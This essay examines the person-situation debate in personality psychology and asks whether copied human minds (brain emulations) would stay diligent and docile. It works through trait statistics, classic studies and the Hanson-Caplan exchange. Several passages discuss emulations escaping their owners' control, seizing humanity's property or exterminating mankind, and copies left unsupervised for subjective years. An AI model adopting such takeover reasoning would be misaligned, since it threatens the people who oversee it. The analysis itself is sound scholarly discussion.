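# The person-situation debate and whether a copied mind would keep its traits in a new environment

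## What the debate is about and why copied minds raise it again

The person-situation debate is a dispute in personality psychology over how much of people's behavior comes from their lasting traits and how much comes from their circumstances. It began in the 1920s, turned bitter after 1968 and had mostly calmed down by the early 2000s, when many researchers on both sides accepted that traits and situations both matter. Brain emulation, a technology some futurists expect, raises the question again. It is software that reproduces a particular human brain closely enough to behave as that person would. An employer with that technology could choose one diligent, obedient person and run a great many copies. Whether the copies stayed diligent and obedient under conditions no human has lived in would depend largely on how much their behavior came from their traits and how much from their circumstances.

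Suppose a firm wants dependable office workers and chooses Ruth, an accounts clerk with fifteen years' experience. Ruth files on time, checks the figures twice and readily does what the manager asks. The firm scans Ruth's brain, makes a million copies and runs them at many times human speed. The copies have no body and no family, and some of them have authority over other copies. Each copy starts with Ruth's mind, but the firm has only seen Ruth be careful in an office, with a manager nearby and a mortgage to pay. It is not obvious what "the same disposition" would mean for a copy that has neither. It could mean that the copy is as careful as Ruth was, that it is more careful than a copy of somebody else would be in the same job, or that it does whatever Ruth would have done in its situation, which may be something nobody has ever seen Ruth do.

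### Traits, states and docility

A trait is a lasting tendency to think, feel and act in a certain way, and its strength varies between people. A state is how a person is acting or feeling at one moment. Psychologists rate states and traits on the same scale, so a clerk who is careful by trait can still be in a careless state. Fleeson (2004), in *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate*, describes the usual way of collecting states. Participants carry a handheld device for a few weeks and rate their current behaviour several times a day, from 1 to 7 on each of five traits. Each person's ratings on a trait form a distribution, and its centre is a fair measure of that trait.

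The five traits are the Big Five, the broad traits that researchers use most: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness. (Fleeson scores neuroticism in reverse, as emotional stability, and calls openness "intellect".) Conscientiousness means being orderly, hard-working and dependable. It is the measured trait closest to diligence, so an employer who wants diligent workers can use a conscientiousness scale.

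Docility, or readiness to accept direction without resistance, is harder to place because no standard trait matches it. Agreeableness is the closest, especially its compliance facet (a facet is a narrower component of a broad trait), which covers giving way in a conflict. But agreeableness also includes sympathy, and a sympathetic person may refuse a cruel instruction. A conscientious person may refuse a careless one. An anxious person may obey out of fear and stop when the fear goes. Someone low in assertiveness, a facet of extraversion, may agree to an instruction and then not carry it out. A high score on any one of the five scales is therefore weak evidence that a person will obey.

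It also matters whom a person is docile towards. In *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person*, Mischel (2004) imagines a man who is highly aggressive with people he has power over and unusually friendly with people who have power over him, and another person with the opposite pattern. The two are equally aggressive on average. An employer who saw only the man's friendly behaviour would judge him docile, and might then put copies of him in charge of other workers.

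### Correlation and standard deviation

Psychologists report most findings on this subject as correlations or in standard deviations. An example with five invented clerks, each rated for carefulness from 1 to 7 in two different weeks, shows how both work.

| Clerk | Week 1 | Week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2 | 3 |
| Ben | 3 | 2 |
| Carla | 4 | 4 |
| Dev | 5 | 6 |
| Ruth | 6 | 5 |

The average is 4 in both weeks. The standard deviation measures the spread around that average. In Week 1, the clerks' distances from the average are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. The squares of those distances average 2, and the standard deviation is the square root of that, about 1.4 points. Dev is one point above the average, or about 0.7 standard deviations. Week 2 has the same standard deviation.

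A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores go together. To calculate it here, we multiply each clerk's distance from the Week 1 average by the same clerk's distance from the Week 2 average, average the five products (1.6), and divide by the two standard deviations multiplied together (2), which gives 0.8. A correlation of 1 means the scores rise together in perfect proportion, 0 means a high score in one set doesn't help predict whether the other score is high or low, and −1 means one score falls in perfect proportion as the other rises.

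Now suppose that every clerk had scored one point lower in Week 2 than in Week 1. The correlation would be a perfect 1, even though the whole office had become less careful. A correlation is not affected by a change that everyone shares equally, so a firm cannot use one to detect such a change.

In *The Person-Situation Debate*, a chapter of a W. W. Norton student textbook, the psychologist David Funder explains the predictive value of a correlation of .40, which critics of trait psychology have treated as small. If half of all people turn out well and half badly, a test that correlates .40 with the outcome predicts correctly about 70 percent of the time, against 50 percent by guessing. (The rule is 50 percent plus half the correlation.) Funder also notes that a weather station's altitude correlates only −.34 with its average daily temperature, though altitude clearly matters. His example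 of a practical use is an employer choosing people for an expensive training course, where 70 percent accuracy is useful because the good choices make up for the bad ones. A firm that chooses one mind and copies it a million times has no other choices to make up for a bad one.

### Four meanings of "traits persist"

People who say that traits persist may be making any of four claims, and the evidence for one is often no evidence for another.

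The simplest claim is that the average level stays the same, so that Ruth, or a whole group of people, is as careful on average next year as this year. A second claim is that people keep their rank, so that the more careful of two clerks this year is still the more careful next year. Psychologists call this rank-order stability and measure it by correlating people's earlier and later scores. A third claim is that people behave consistently across situations. Mischel and Shoda (1995), in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, explain that researchers have traditionally defined this cross-situational consistency by rank as well, meaning that the people who show most of some behaviour in one situation should also show most of it in another. By this definition, everyone can talk less at a seminar than at a party and still be consistent, as long as the same people talk most at both.

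The remaining claim is about the if-then profile, a person's stable pattern of acting one way in one kind of situation and another way in another. Lakey (2016), in *Understanding the P×S Aspect of Within-Person Variation*, gives an exact definition. Take a person's score in a situation, subtract that person's average over all situations, subtract everybody's average in that situation, and add back the overall average:

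profile effect = score − person's average − situation's average + overall average

In Lakey's made-up example about anxiety, one person scores 9 at funerals. That person averages 6.7 over all situations, people in general average 7.3 at funerals, and the overall average is 5.9. From the averages alone, one would expect a score of 6.7 + 7.3 − 5.9 = 8.1. The extra 0.9 is specific to this person at funerals, and the full set of such differences across situations makes up the person's profile. Lakey also cites research on Dutch and Italian students who rated themselves on the Big Five in a wide range of situations. Personal averages, situations and personal profiles each accounted for about 12 percent of the variance in their ratings. On those figures, knowing a person's profile is about as useful as knowing their average.

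The example of Ruth and a colleague, Paul, shows how some of the claims can be true while others are false. Their carefulness, again on a scale from 1 to 7, depends on the kind of situation, and the copies divide their time among these situations differently from the clerks.

| Situation | Share of time in the office | Share of time as a copy | Ruth | Paul |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A manager checks the work | 50% | 10% | 6 | 4 |
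| Routine work alone | 40% | 30% | 5 | 4 |
| In charge of others | 10% | 60% | 2 | 4 |

Ruth averages 5.2 for carefulness in the office and Paul averages 4, so the firm copies Ruth. Her copies behave in each situation exactly as she did, so her if-then profile has survived intact. But their average falls to 3.3 because they spend most of their time in charge of others. Paul's copies would still average 4, so the ranking has reversed. There was never any agreement across situations to preserve, since Ruth was more careful than Paul when a manager was watching and less careful when in charge. An employer who saw only the office average would have had no warning of the drop, because Ruth spent only a tenth of her week in charge.

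Other combinations are also possible. If copying made both clerks one point less careful in every situation, their rank order and the shape of each profile would stay the same, but the average level would drop. A copy of Ruth that stayed in the old office and scored 5, 5.5 and 5 in the three situations would keep Ruth's average of 5.2 but almost none of Ruth's pattern.

Much of the evidence in personality psychology is about how people rank relative to one another, because researchers usually compute correlations. Rank helps a firm decide whom to scan. Once it has scanned Ruth, the firm needs her profile to predict how careful the copies will be in the situations it puts them in. That includes the parts of her profile that office life seldom brought out.

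### The dispute from Allport to Fleeson

The American psychologist Gordon Allport made the trait a central idea of the field in the 1930s. He and an assistant, Henry Odbert, counted 17,953 English words for describing people's characteristics, and Allport took this as a sign that such differences are real and important. According to *If Gordon Allport was right*, he thought that circumstances matter more in structured situations and inner tendencies matter more in unstructured ones. Later trait researchers often dropped that qualification and looked for people who would rank high or low on a trait in any situation. In 1968 Walter Mischel reviewed that research in *Personality and Assessment* and reported that behaviour in one situation seldom correlated above .30 or .40 with behaviour in another. Many psychologists read the book as an attempt to abolish their subject. Mischel has since called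 this a misreading and says he meant that researchers had looked for stability in the wrong place. Their reading had some basis, though, since the book called the idea of traits as broad dispositions "untenable".

Through the 1970s and early 1980s, personality psychologists defended traits while social psychologists collected demonstrations of the power of situations. The dispute eased largely because researchers began to separate single acts from averages. Fleeson argued in 2004 that both sides had been right. Traits predict behaviour poorly at any given moment, and the typical person varies more from one occasion to the next than people differ from each other on average. But when the same behaviour is averaged over a week, the correlation between one week and another is around .9. Funder thinks the argument continues at a low level, but few psychologists now defend either extreme. Fleeson's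 participants were going about their daily lives in both weeks, with much the same jobs and households. Their weekly averages could agree so well partly because their weeks were alike, so the firm in the example can't infer from this correlation what would happen in a week unlike anything the person has lived through.

### Emulations, templates and copies

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) defines an emulation as a model that produces a brain's outputs by running the same internal causal processes, at some chosen level of biological detail. It calls a model that only matches the outputs a simulation. Its example is a language model trained on someone's diary, which can write in the diarist's style but would probably invent a childhood memory if asked about one the diary leaves out. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it was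 missing. The template is the scanned person, or a saved state of an emulation, from which an operator makes working copies. *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016), which forecasts an economy run on such copies, describes each one as starting with exactly the memories and mental habits of its original and diverging as its experiences differ.

Nobody can do this yet. Zanichelli and colleagues report that no method has recorded a whole brain at the level of single neurons and single spikes in any organism. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes the largest wiring map to date, which covers about 166,000 neurons of a male fruit fly, compared with some 86 billion in a human brain.

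Better engineering would not settle whether a copy of Ruth would stay careful, and Zanichelli and colleagues expressly leave the preservation of personality out of their scope. A perfect emulation responds as Ruth would, for the same inner reasons, so if Ruth is careless when in charge of others, a faithful copy is careless too. Mischel's theory makes such a change in behavior more than a remote possibility. He sees no reason to expect a person to act the same way in two situations unless both mean the same thing to that person, and it is hard to say what running at high speed among a million duplicates would mean to an accounts clerk.

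Ordinary people also partly choose their situations. Li and Wilt (2025), in *Situated selves*, treat choosing situations as one of the phases through which personality is expressed. Some of Ruth's steadiness may come from having picked a quiet office and stayed there, and a copy whose owner assigns its work cannot keep itself steady that way.

The copies could also change over time. Hanson's typical working copy runs at a thousand times human speed, so it gains nearly three years of experience in a calendar day. Even if nothing in Ruth's profile worried the firm at the time of the scan, the copies could develop a different profile within a week. A change caused by the new life would look much the same to the firm as a reaction that was in Ruth all along, but the two call for different evidence. Testing Ruth in the right situation before the scan might have revealed the reaction, whereas the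 change could appear only after the copies had lived that life for a while.

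## The forecast that diligent and docile people would be copied

The economist Robin Hanson argues that competition would fill an economy of emulations with copies of very few people, all unusually hard-working. His colleague Bryan Caplan (2016) expects those people to be unusually docile as well. They disagree about much else, but both infer the copies' behavior from the traits of the people copied.

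### Why a few people would fill the economy

The argument goes back to *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994), which uses the example of a contract lawyer whose mind now runs as software. Somebody offers to pay for a copy. The lawyer doesn't mind being copied, and agrees if the copy could earn enough for a life worth living. The copy can borrow money for its hardware and repay the loan from its wages. The same offer makes sense for each further copy until the growing supply of lawyers lowers the wage to the least this one will accept. Lawyers who want more lose their jobs. A handful of people willing to copy themselves on these terms would set the wage for the whole profession, and a large share of the remaining lawyers could be copies of one person.

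Hanson concluded that falling wages would select for "capable people willing to work for low wages" who value life even when it is hard. Investors would speed this up by lending to the capable people with the most "extreme and pliable values", since these borrowers would be the most likely to repay.

The bioethicist James Hughes disliked this forecast but took it seriously. In *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (2007), he pointed out that employers already prefer people who work long hours, stay loyal and never organise, and he feared that the market would select "diligent subsistence drones". He wanted laws to prevent this, including a 50-hour limit on the working week and a ban on drugs or chips that make workers loyal. Hanson thought that only severe limits on the number of copies per person would stop the selection.

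In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects that once employers can choose among a thousand scanned people, wages will fall to within about four times the cost of the hardware, and copies of the thousand most productive humans will do most of the work. In an interview for *When Simulations Replace Reality* (Horgan), he put the number of humans at a few hundred. These copies would be about as exceptional as Olympic medallists or heads of state, and would work perhaps twelve hours of each day as they experience it. Hanson expects them to have the traits that go with productivity among human workers, so they would be conscientious, agreeable, extraverted and calm, and more likely to be religious, to be married and to get up early.

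In the book's *Introduction*, Hanson describes them as law-abiding but "more defiant of rules and authority when young", so they aren't simply obedient. He also expects them to flatter their bosses more and criticise them less, but he models this on people who get and keep power. Such deference might not last once a copy had power of its own.

### Caplan's case for docility

Caplan expects employers to copy docile people because an owner of docile workers saves the cost of frightening them into compliance. He also thinks Hanson's own premises support this forecast. Hanson often argues that copies would do what humans do in the same situation, but he also insists that employers would copy only a tiny, hand-picked sample of people. Caplan asked why they wouldn't pick the most "robot-like" people they could find, humble workaholics who have little personal life and serve without complaint.

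Caplan set out the full argument in July 2016. Most people would not see emulations as human, so the law would not protect them. Humans would decide which brains to copy and what circumstances the copies woke up in. Apart from morals and law, an owner's only reason to go easy on a slave is not knowing how much the slave can do. (Caplan notes elsewhere that an owner who threatens to execute everyone below the 90th percentile of output has to kill 90 percent of the workforce.) Copying removes this uncertainty, because the owner can make a few dozen copies, give them life-or-death incentives to excel, see what they achieve, and then hold every other copy to that standard under threat of pain. Caplan sees little reason to fear organised rebellion, because the owner has selected for docility, much as farmers do with livestock.

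The danger to humans depends heavily on that selection. Caplan calculates that if emulations had ordinary human psychology, even a 0.5 percent chance that any one generation would seize humanity's property comes to about 40 percent per human year. That is correct if about a hundred generations pass in a year, since 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ is roughly 0.39. If docility cut the risk per generation tenfold, the annual risk would still be about 5 percent. Hanson, who does expect human-like emulations, also takes the danger seriously. Commenting on Caplan's account of a debate between them in October 2016, he put the chance that emulations would exterminate mankind within a year at 30 percent at most.

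Caplan's test would show what a mind can do when the alternative is death, though, rather than how docile it is. That is little guide to what it would do if the threat weakened or nobody was looking. Peter McCluskey, who commented on Caplan's post, pointed out that even an owner who checked on the workers once a day would be leaving them alone for what they experienced as years. He compared them to sailors on the longest voyages of past centuries.

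### Hanson's reply

Hanson agrees that competition would select the most productive people, but he doesn't think they are docile. He says employers like docility but like other qualities more, and the workers they most want are far from the most docile. Caplan answers that an employer choosing from billions of people would not have to compromise. Hanson replies that a few actors, musicians, athletes and writers already supply the whole world and can be chosen from everyone alive, yet they are not extremely docile.

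This is better evidence about talent than about what owners would want. Film stars can turn down a part, and audiences have no particular reason to care whether they take orders, but someone who owned a star would care. Caplan similarly objects that research on what motivates workers covers people who are free to quit.

Hanson makes a better argument in *Alexander on Age of Em*, his reply to the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, who had predicted emulations with no thought beyond the task in front of them. He says such a mind would be worse at its job. Workers who take breaks get more done, a wandering mind comes across hidden problems and opportunities, and people who attend only to the immediate task often lose out to those who build relationships and follow office politics. This counts against workers who are docile because they think only about the task, but it doesn't rule out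 docile workers in general.

In *The Future of Slavery*, Hanson found docility grouped with submissiveness and dependence under "passivity", which among the Big Five is most strongly associated with high neuroticism, and also with high agreeableness and low openness. Of these, only agreeableness helps in most jobs, and neurotic people tend to be less productive. Workers who are both calm and docile are unusual, so an employer who insists on both traits will pass over many of the ablest candidates.

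Hanson also reports that research on hiring and on how owners chose slaves puts little emphasis on docility, though some of his own evidence suggests otherwise. Buyers in the American South paid more for a slave who came with a guarantee against running away, and less for one whose owner had chosen to sell rather than been forced to. They may well have valued something like docility and suspected that owners who chose to sell were getting rid of people who lacked it. Bradley Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, objected that parts of Hanson's review of the history are wrong and others contestable, so neither side should rely on it much.

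The two economists measured how much of their disagreement depends on who gets copied. Caplan checked the claims on a few randomly chosen pages of Hanson's book. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson counts 19 claims that Caplan could fairly judge. Caplan rejected 12, six of them only because he assumed emulations would be robot-like. He commented that the entire analysis depends on which people get emulated, and that no standard academic theory settles who that would be.

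### The argument as five premises

Whether the employer wants Hanson's high achievers or Caplan's servants, choosing them by their traits only works if five things are true.

1. The traits can be measured in ordinary life. The evidence comes from studies that observe the same people in many situations and from diary studies, which show how much of a person's behaviour an employer would have to see before trusting the measurement.
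2. The traits cause the wanted behaviour. A clerk may be careful only because the office leaves no room for carelessness. Experiments that change the situation can test this, and so can workplace studies of when traits show in behaviour.
3. The traits survive copying. There is no direct evidence yet. Hanson expected that a nearly good enough emulation, one that got the hormonal regulation of emotions wrong, for example, would probably go mad or attempt suicide. A smaller error might only make a patient person irritable, which would be harder to notice.
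4. The traits survive the new conditions. The nearest evidence is what people do when their incentives, their supervision or their power over others change, together with long-running panels that follow people through major life events.
5. The copies stay alike. Identical twins and cloned animals are the closest comparison. Diary studies matter here too, because one person's behaviour varies from hour to hour, and a million copies in a million different moments would vary at least as much.

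If all five premises hold, the employer can get a diligent and docile workforce by copying a diligent and docile person. But the conclusion can be doubtful even if each premise is likely. If each had a 90 percent chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all five were true would be about 59 percent.

Caplan's forecast depends more on the last two than Hanson's does. In Caplan's scenario, an owner tests a few dozen copies, then mistreats millions, and needs all of them to stay docile. Hanson's copies mostly agree to the work beforehand, so his forecast requires less obedience. It also requires less uniformity, and in 1994 Hanson doubted that there would be much. He expected a copy in a family of a million to try especially hard to differ from the others, including in its values.

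### Whether adaptation and selection can both be right

Hanson seems to explain the traits of emulations in two ways that are in tension. In the *Introduction*, he tells readers that new habits and attitudes come less from moral progress than they think, and more from "people adapting to new situations". On this view, foragers, farmers and office workers think differently because they live differently. If that is so, the attitudes of a person scanned in an office might be a poor guide to those of a copy living a far stranger life. Hanson reasons this way when he expects emulations to care more than people now do about order, hierarchy and religion because they would be poor. But he expects them to be conscientious and calm because people with those traits would be chosen for copying.

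In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson defends the idea of workaholic emulations by noting that men in the United States, France and Germany worked 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850. Over a six-day week, that is eleven to twelve and a half hours a day, the same as he forecasts for emulations. But nobody had picked those men out of billions for their diligence. If ordinary people worked such hours when their circumstances required it, circumstances alone might produce the twelve-hour day, and a change in circumstances might end it.

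The two ideas are compatible. Hanson contrasts adaptation with moral progress, not with personality, and a new situation could shift everyone's attitudes without changing people's rank order. But this assumes that rank order stays the same after the move, and in the example of Ruth and Paul it did not.

Hanson's forecast is strongest if selection comes after adaptation. Competition would then reward people whose copies turned out to be productive in the new conditions, whatever those people had been like as humans. Copies that adapted badly would lose their jobs to copies that adapted well, and the people left would be those whose if-then profiles happened to include hard work in that kind of life. This reading would also explain the word "pliable" in the 1994 essay, since an investor might prefer a mind that adapts to the job over one that never changes.

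If the forecast relies on this kind of selection, it no longer rests on traits observed before the scan. Selection favours productive workers, whatever their other traits. To call them conscientious and agreeable, Hanson still has to assume that the traits that go with productivity in human jobs would also go with it in the copies' jobs. Selection also helps an economy more than it helps a single employer. An economy can try a thousand people and keep the ones who work out, but a firm that scans Ruth because of her fifteen good years has to commit before it sees how her copies perform, unless it can test some first. And the market removes only faults that affect output. A copy that would disobey in some rare situation earns as much as one that never would, until that situation comes up.

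Age would change the copies as well. Hanson expects most working emulations to be subjectively old, from about 50 to a few centuries. He expects them to lie less, commit fewer crimes and become calmer, more agreeable, more conscientious and more open as they age. No human has lived long enough to show whether such changes would continue past the first century. In the correlations Hanson found, docility rises with agreeableness but falls with calm and openness, so these changes would not all make a copy more docile.

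He also thinks that minds become inflexible within a few subjective centuries, because complex systems that have adapted to one environment get worse at adapting to another, and that they then have to retire because younger minds outcompete them. A mind running at a thousand times human speed would live through three centuries in less than four months. Until then, growing inflexibility might help a copy of a careful clerk stay careful if the work stayed the same, but the copy might be careful about the wrong things if the work changed.

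## Studies that observe the same people in many situations

An employer who wants to choose a mind by its traits first has to measure those traits. The most direct way is to observe the same person in several situations and check whether their behaviour is consistent. Psychologists have done this since the 1920s, mostly with children and students, and have found much less consistency than they expected.

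### The honesty tests of 1928

Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May wanted to know whether some children are honest and others dishonest, or whether honesty depends on the occasion. They gave more than 10,000 American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie or steal when the children had every reason to think nobody could tell. In one test, pupils sat an exam and the researchers secretly recorded their answers, then returned the papers with an answer key for the pupils to mark themselves. The researchers could then identify cheats by their changed answers. In another, children had to put marks inside small circles with their eyes shut, which nobody could do well without peeping. In other tests, the researchers left coins where a child could pocket them, or let children report their own scores in athletic contests.

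A child who cheated on one test was only slightly more likely than other children to cheat on a different kind of test. The correlation between different tests averaged a little over .20. By the rule in Funder's textbook (50 percent plus half the correlation), that is enough to guess correctly about 60 percent of the time whether a child will be more or less honest than average on the next test. Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty is not a single trait. They thought that children learn to be honest in particular situations, and that this learning carries over only a little to others.

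Krahé, in *Personality and Social Psychology*, dates the start of the controversy to this study and Allport's 1937 criticism of it. Allport objected that the low correlations showed only that children are not all consistent in the same way. Adults count cheating at sums and pocketing coins as two examples of dishonesty, but a child who cheats for fear of failing may see no connection between them.

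Theodore Newcomb got an even lower figure in 1929. He studied how outgoing 51 boys were in 21 situations at a summer camp, using daily records of behavior such as how much of the time a boy talked at meals. According to Mischel, the average correlation between situations was about .14, and Newcomb was so shocked that he eventually gave up personality research and became a social psychologist.

Results like these still matter to philosophers who ask whether people have virtues. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016), John Doris argues from experiments on helping and obedience that most people lack traits such as compassion, if having a trait means showing it across widely different situations. But he accepts "local" traits that hold in a narrow kind of situation, such as being temperate when eating at home. A local trait could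 be enough for an employer as long as the job stayed within that kind of situation. If Ruth, the accounts clerk in the earlier example, is careful only with figures, at a desk, with a manager nearby, that is enough for her present employer, but it is little evidence that a copy of her would be careful when managing other copies.

### What Mischel claimed in 1968

By 1968 Mischel could draw on forty years of studies, which typically correlated people's answers to a personality questionnaire with something they did, or their behaviour in one situation with their behaviour in another. He summarised the findings as a ceiling of about .30, and called a correlation of this size a "personality coefficient". He based the ceiling on these findings rather than on a theory, and a higher correlation is mathematically possible. Richard Nisbett later raised the ceiling to .40. A correlation of .30 accounts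 for 9 percent of the variance in behaviour (.30 squared), leaving 91 percent unexplained.

Mischel disputed the assumption that traits and behaviour correspond directly, so that a person with more of a trait shows more of the matching behaviour than other people in nearly every situation. He did not claim that people change from one year to the next, that behaviour is random, or that everybody responds to a situation in the same way. Krahé notes that nobody in the debate seriously disputed stability over time, and that the argument was about consistency across situations. These distinctions were lost as Mischel's argument spread. Decades later, a student told him about a state licensing exam for psychologists on which "Mischel" was the correct answer to a question about who does not believe in personality.

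His critics were open to a similar charge of attacking a position nobody held, and so were some of his allies. Situationists, who hold that circumstances largely determine behaviour, often argued against the idea that a dominant person is equally dominant everywhere. Trait psychologists did not believe that either. They expected people to keep their rank, and the low correlations counted against that too. (Situations don't predict single acts especially well either, when researchers express their effects as correlations.)

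### Epstein's reply and the arithmetic of averaging

In 1979 Seymour Epstein argued that researchers had been wrong to try to predict single acts. A single act is a poor measure of a trait, much as a single exam question is a poor measure of how well someone knows history. Epstein collected self-ratings, ratings by other people and objective records of behaviour over many days. The correlations between one day and another were often as low as those Mischel had reported, but they rose to high levels as Epstein averaged over more days.

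The Spearman-Brown formula, which psychologists had used for decades to work out how long a test should be, predicts the rise. If single acts correlate *r* with one another, the averages of two separate sets of *k* acts correlate

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

If single acts correlate .20 with each other, two averages of 25 acts each would correlate 25 × .20 / (1 + 24 × .20) = 5 / 5.8, or .86.

To see where this comes from, suppose each act reflects the person's general level plus something peculiar to that act, such as a headache or an unusually dull column of figures. If two acts correlate .20, the general level accounts for .20 of the variance in single acts and the peculiar part for the other .80. Averaging 25 acts leaves the .20 unchanged, because the general level is the same in all of them. The peculiar parts differ from act to act and mostly cancel out, so their variance falls to .80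 / 25, or .032. The general level now accounts for .20 / .232 of the variance in the averages, which is again .86.

The same reasoning shows how well an average predicts one further act.

| Acts in the average | Correlation with another average of as many acts | Correlation with one further act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .20 | .20 |
| 5 | .56 | .33 |
| 25 | .86 | .42 |
| 100 | .96 | .44 |

The values in the right-hand column barely rise after 25 acts and can never exceed .45, the square root of .20. Even if a firm watched Ruth for a century, it would still predict poorly what she will do at a particular moment.

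This also explains how Mischel and Epstein could both be right about the numbers. Newcomb's boys' behaviour in one situation correlated .14 on average with their behaviour in another. A perfect measure of how outgoing each boy was in general would correlate .37 with his behaviour in any one situation, which is about Mischel's ceiling. Yet by the Spearman-Brown formula, a boy's average over all 21 situations would correlate .77 with his average over another 21 of the same sort. Newcomb gave up on the subject because of these data, although Epstein could have drawn an encouraging conclusion from them.

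In *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency*, Diener and Larsen (1984) found the same pattern in ordinary life. They collected reports from 42 people on 3,512 occasions, about 84 per person. Single responses were seldom consistent from one situation to another, but people's averages were stable over time and consistent across situations.

In his W. W. Norton textbook, Funder argues that averages are usually what we want anyway. He says someone choosing a roommate or an employee cares more about how that person usually behaves in "the various relevant situations of life" than about what they will do at a particular time and place. That seems right for most hiring, but an employer of emulations would have to say which situations are relevant.

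Averaging also loses information. Mischel and Shoda compare it to describing a climate. It is useful to know that San Francisco is cooler and wetter than Los Angeles, but a meteorologist who recorded only such averages would never learn how weather works or how to predict tomorrow's weather. Epstein warned in a later paper that averaging the wrong things together can lose information and even make a measure less reliable. He agreed with Mischel that behaviour is often highly specific to the situation, and he thought this was the reason to average.

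### Stable over time, inconsistent across situations

Epstein had mostly averaged over days, and one person's days may be much alike. High correlations between days could therefore show only that people act the same way in familiar situations, which Mischel had never denied. In 1982 Mischel and Philip Peake published a study that separated consistency over time in similar situations from consistency across different situations.

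Researchers repeatedly observed 63 students at Carleton College, in Minnesota, over a semester, in settings that included classrooms, dormitories and the library. Other undergraduates had told the researchers beforehand which behaviours counted as conscientious at the college and where to look for them. Students' conscientiousness was stable within a particular kind of situation, so someone who was more conscientious than most in the library early in the semester was likely to be so later. But the correlations across different kinds of situation were low, well under .20 on average, and a student could be above most others in one place and distinctly below them in another.

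Mischel and Peake observed each behaviour on several occasions and averaged the results, which removed much of the day-to-day noise. The correlations between different situations still stayed low, so this noise could not be the whole explanation. They concluded that psychologists should understand consistency purely as stability over time and stop looking for it across situations, a conclusion Krahé calls radical.

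Epstein, Funder, Daryl Bem and James Conley replied, as did Douglas Jackson and Sampo Paunonen. Epstein's main complaint was that Mischel and Peake had averaged over occasions but not over situations. He understood a broad trait as what remains after averaging over both. Jackson and Paunonen questioned the measures, arguing that a tidy room and an essay handed in on time don't necessarily come from one trait just because students call them equally conscientious.

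Both replies are reasonable, but neither helps the firm much. If tidiness and punctuality have separate causes, then "conscientious" is a looser description of Ruth than it sounds, and the firm would have to check each kind of diligence it wants separately. If the trait appears only in an average over many situations, they have to be the right mixture of situations. According to Funder's textbook, how loudly people talk and how much they gesture tend to carry over from one situation to the next, whereas behaviour directed at a goal, such as trying to impress somebody, depends more on the situation. The second kind includes nearly everything an employer pays for.

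A low average could hide a few very consistent people. Krahé imagines four people, two who change dramatically between situations and two who stay much the same. The changes scramble the group's rank order, so the correlation is low even though half the group is consistent. Since the firm needs only one mind, it might not care about the average if it could find somebody who is careful everywhere.

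Bem and Andrea Allen had suggested in 1974 that researchers could find consistent people by asking them, and their first results were encouraging. But in the Carleton data, students who thought of themselves as consistently conscientious were no more consistent across situations than students who thought of themselves as variable. When Mischel and Shoda went back to the data, they found that the self-described consistent students had a fairly stable pattern of being more conscientious in some situations than in others, with an average correlation of nearly .5 between one time and another. Among the students who saw themselves as inconsistent, the correlation was negligible. So if Ruth tells an interviewer that she is always careful, she may be correctly noticing that she is careful in the same places every week.

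### If-then profiles at a summer camp

Yuichi Shoda, Mischel and Jack Wright set out to measure such patterns directly and published the main results in 1994. They worked at a six-week residential summer camp for children aged 7 to 13 with behaviour problems, particularly aggression and poor self-control. Trained staff observed each child for an average of 167 hours.

Earlier researchers had usually defined a situation by its place or activity, such as the dining hall or woodwork. Shoda and colleagues thought that what happened between people in the dining hall mattered more. They first asked children and staff to describe other children so that a stranger would know them equally well, and noted the qualifications that people added without prompting, such as "when someone teases him about his glasses". These mostly concerned two things, whether an encounter was pleasant or unpleasant and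 whether the other person was an adult or a child. The researchers settled on five situations that came up all over the camp:

- another child teased, provoked or threatened the child
- an adult warned the child
- an adult punished the child with time out from the group's activity
- another child made a friendly approach
- an adult praised the child

The researchers scored each child's behaviour relative to how the other children behaved in the same situation, which removes the effect the situation has on everyone. If the simplest theory of traits were right, each child's remaining variation across situations would be noise, and a child's profile from one set of encounters would be unrelated to the same child's profile from another set.

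The researchers split the encounters into two sets and correlated each child's two profiles. Child 9 was far more verbally aggressive than the others when an adult gave a warning, and less aggressive than average when another child was friendly. The correlation between Child 9's two profiles was .89. Child 28's aggression was highest, relative to the other children's, when someone made a friendly approach.

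| Behaviour | Average profile stability, five situations | Average profile stability, three unpleasant situations |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal aggression | .47 | .48 |
| Compliance | .41 | .45 |
| Whining | .28 | .08 |
| Prosocial talk | .19 | .20 |

The figures for compliance matter most here, because compliance is the nearest thing to docility in any of these studies. Each child had their own pattern of when they gave in, and these patterns were about as stable when the researchers looked only at teasing, warnings and punishment. Calling a child at this camp obedient was therefore incomplete without saying who was telling the child what to do, and how.

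These correlations are modest. If the two sets are treated as halves of a longer test, the Spearman-Brown formula raises the .41 to about .58, a rough estimate of the stability of a profile based on all the encounters. That profile covers five situations and required 167 hours of observation per child. Both sets came from the same summer, so the study can't show whether a profile lasts for years, and children who needed treatment for aggression may have sharper patterns than an adult clerk. But the results are hard to attribute to chance, since pure noise would give an average stability of zero.

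Shoda found in 1990 that the more stable people's if-then profiles are, the less consistency one can expect in their behaviour across situations. The low correlations that had troubled psychologists since Hartshorne and May were partly a result of these stable patterns.

### The cognitive-affective model

Mischel and Shoda built a theory to explain how one unchanging personality could produce such varied behaviour. They describe personality as a network of five kinds of mental unit:

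- ways of interpreting people and situations
- expectations and beliefs
- feelings, including bodily reactions
- goals and values
- abilities, and plans for controlling one's own behaviour

Features of a situation activate some of the units, which activate or suppress others and eventually produce behaviour. People differ in which units come to mind easily and in how the units connect. A person's active units change from one situation to the next while the connections stay the same, so the person reacts differently in different situations but the same way each time a given situation returns. Mischel and Shoda's computer simulations of such networks produced both stable differences in average behaviour and stable if-then profiles.

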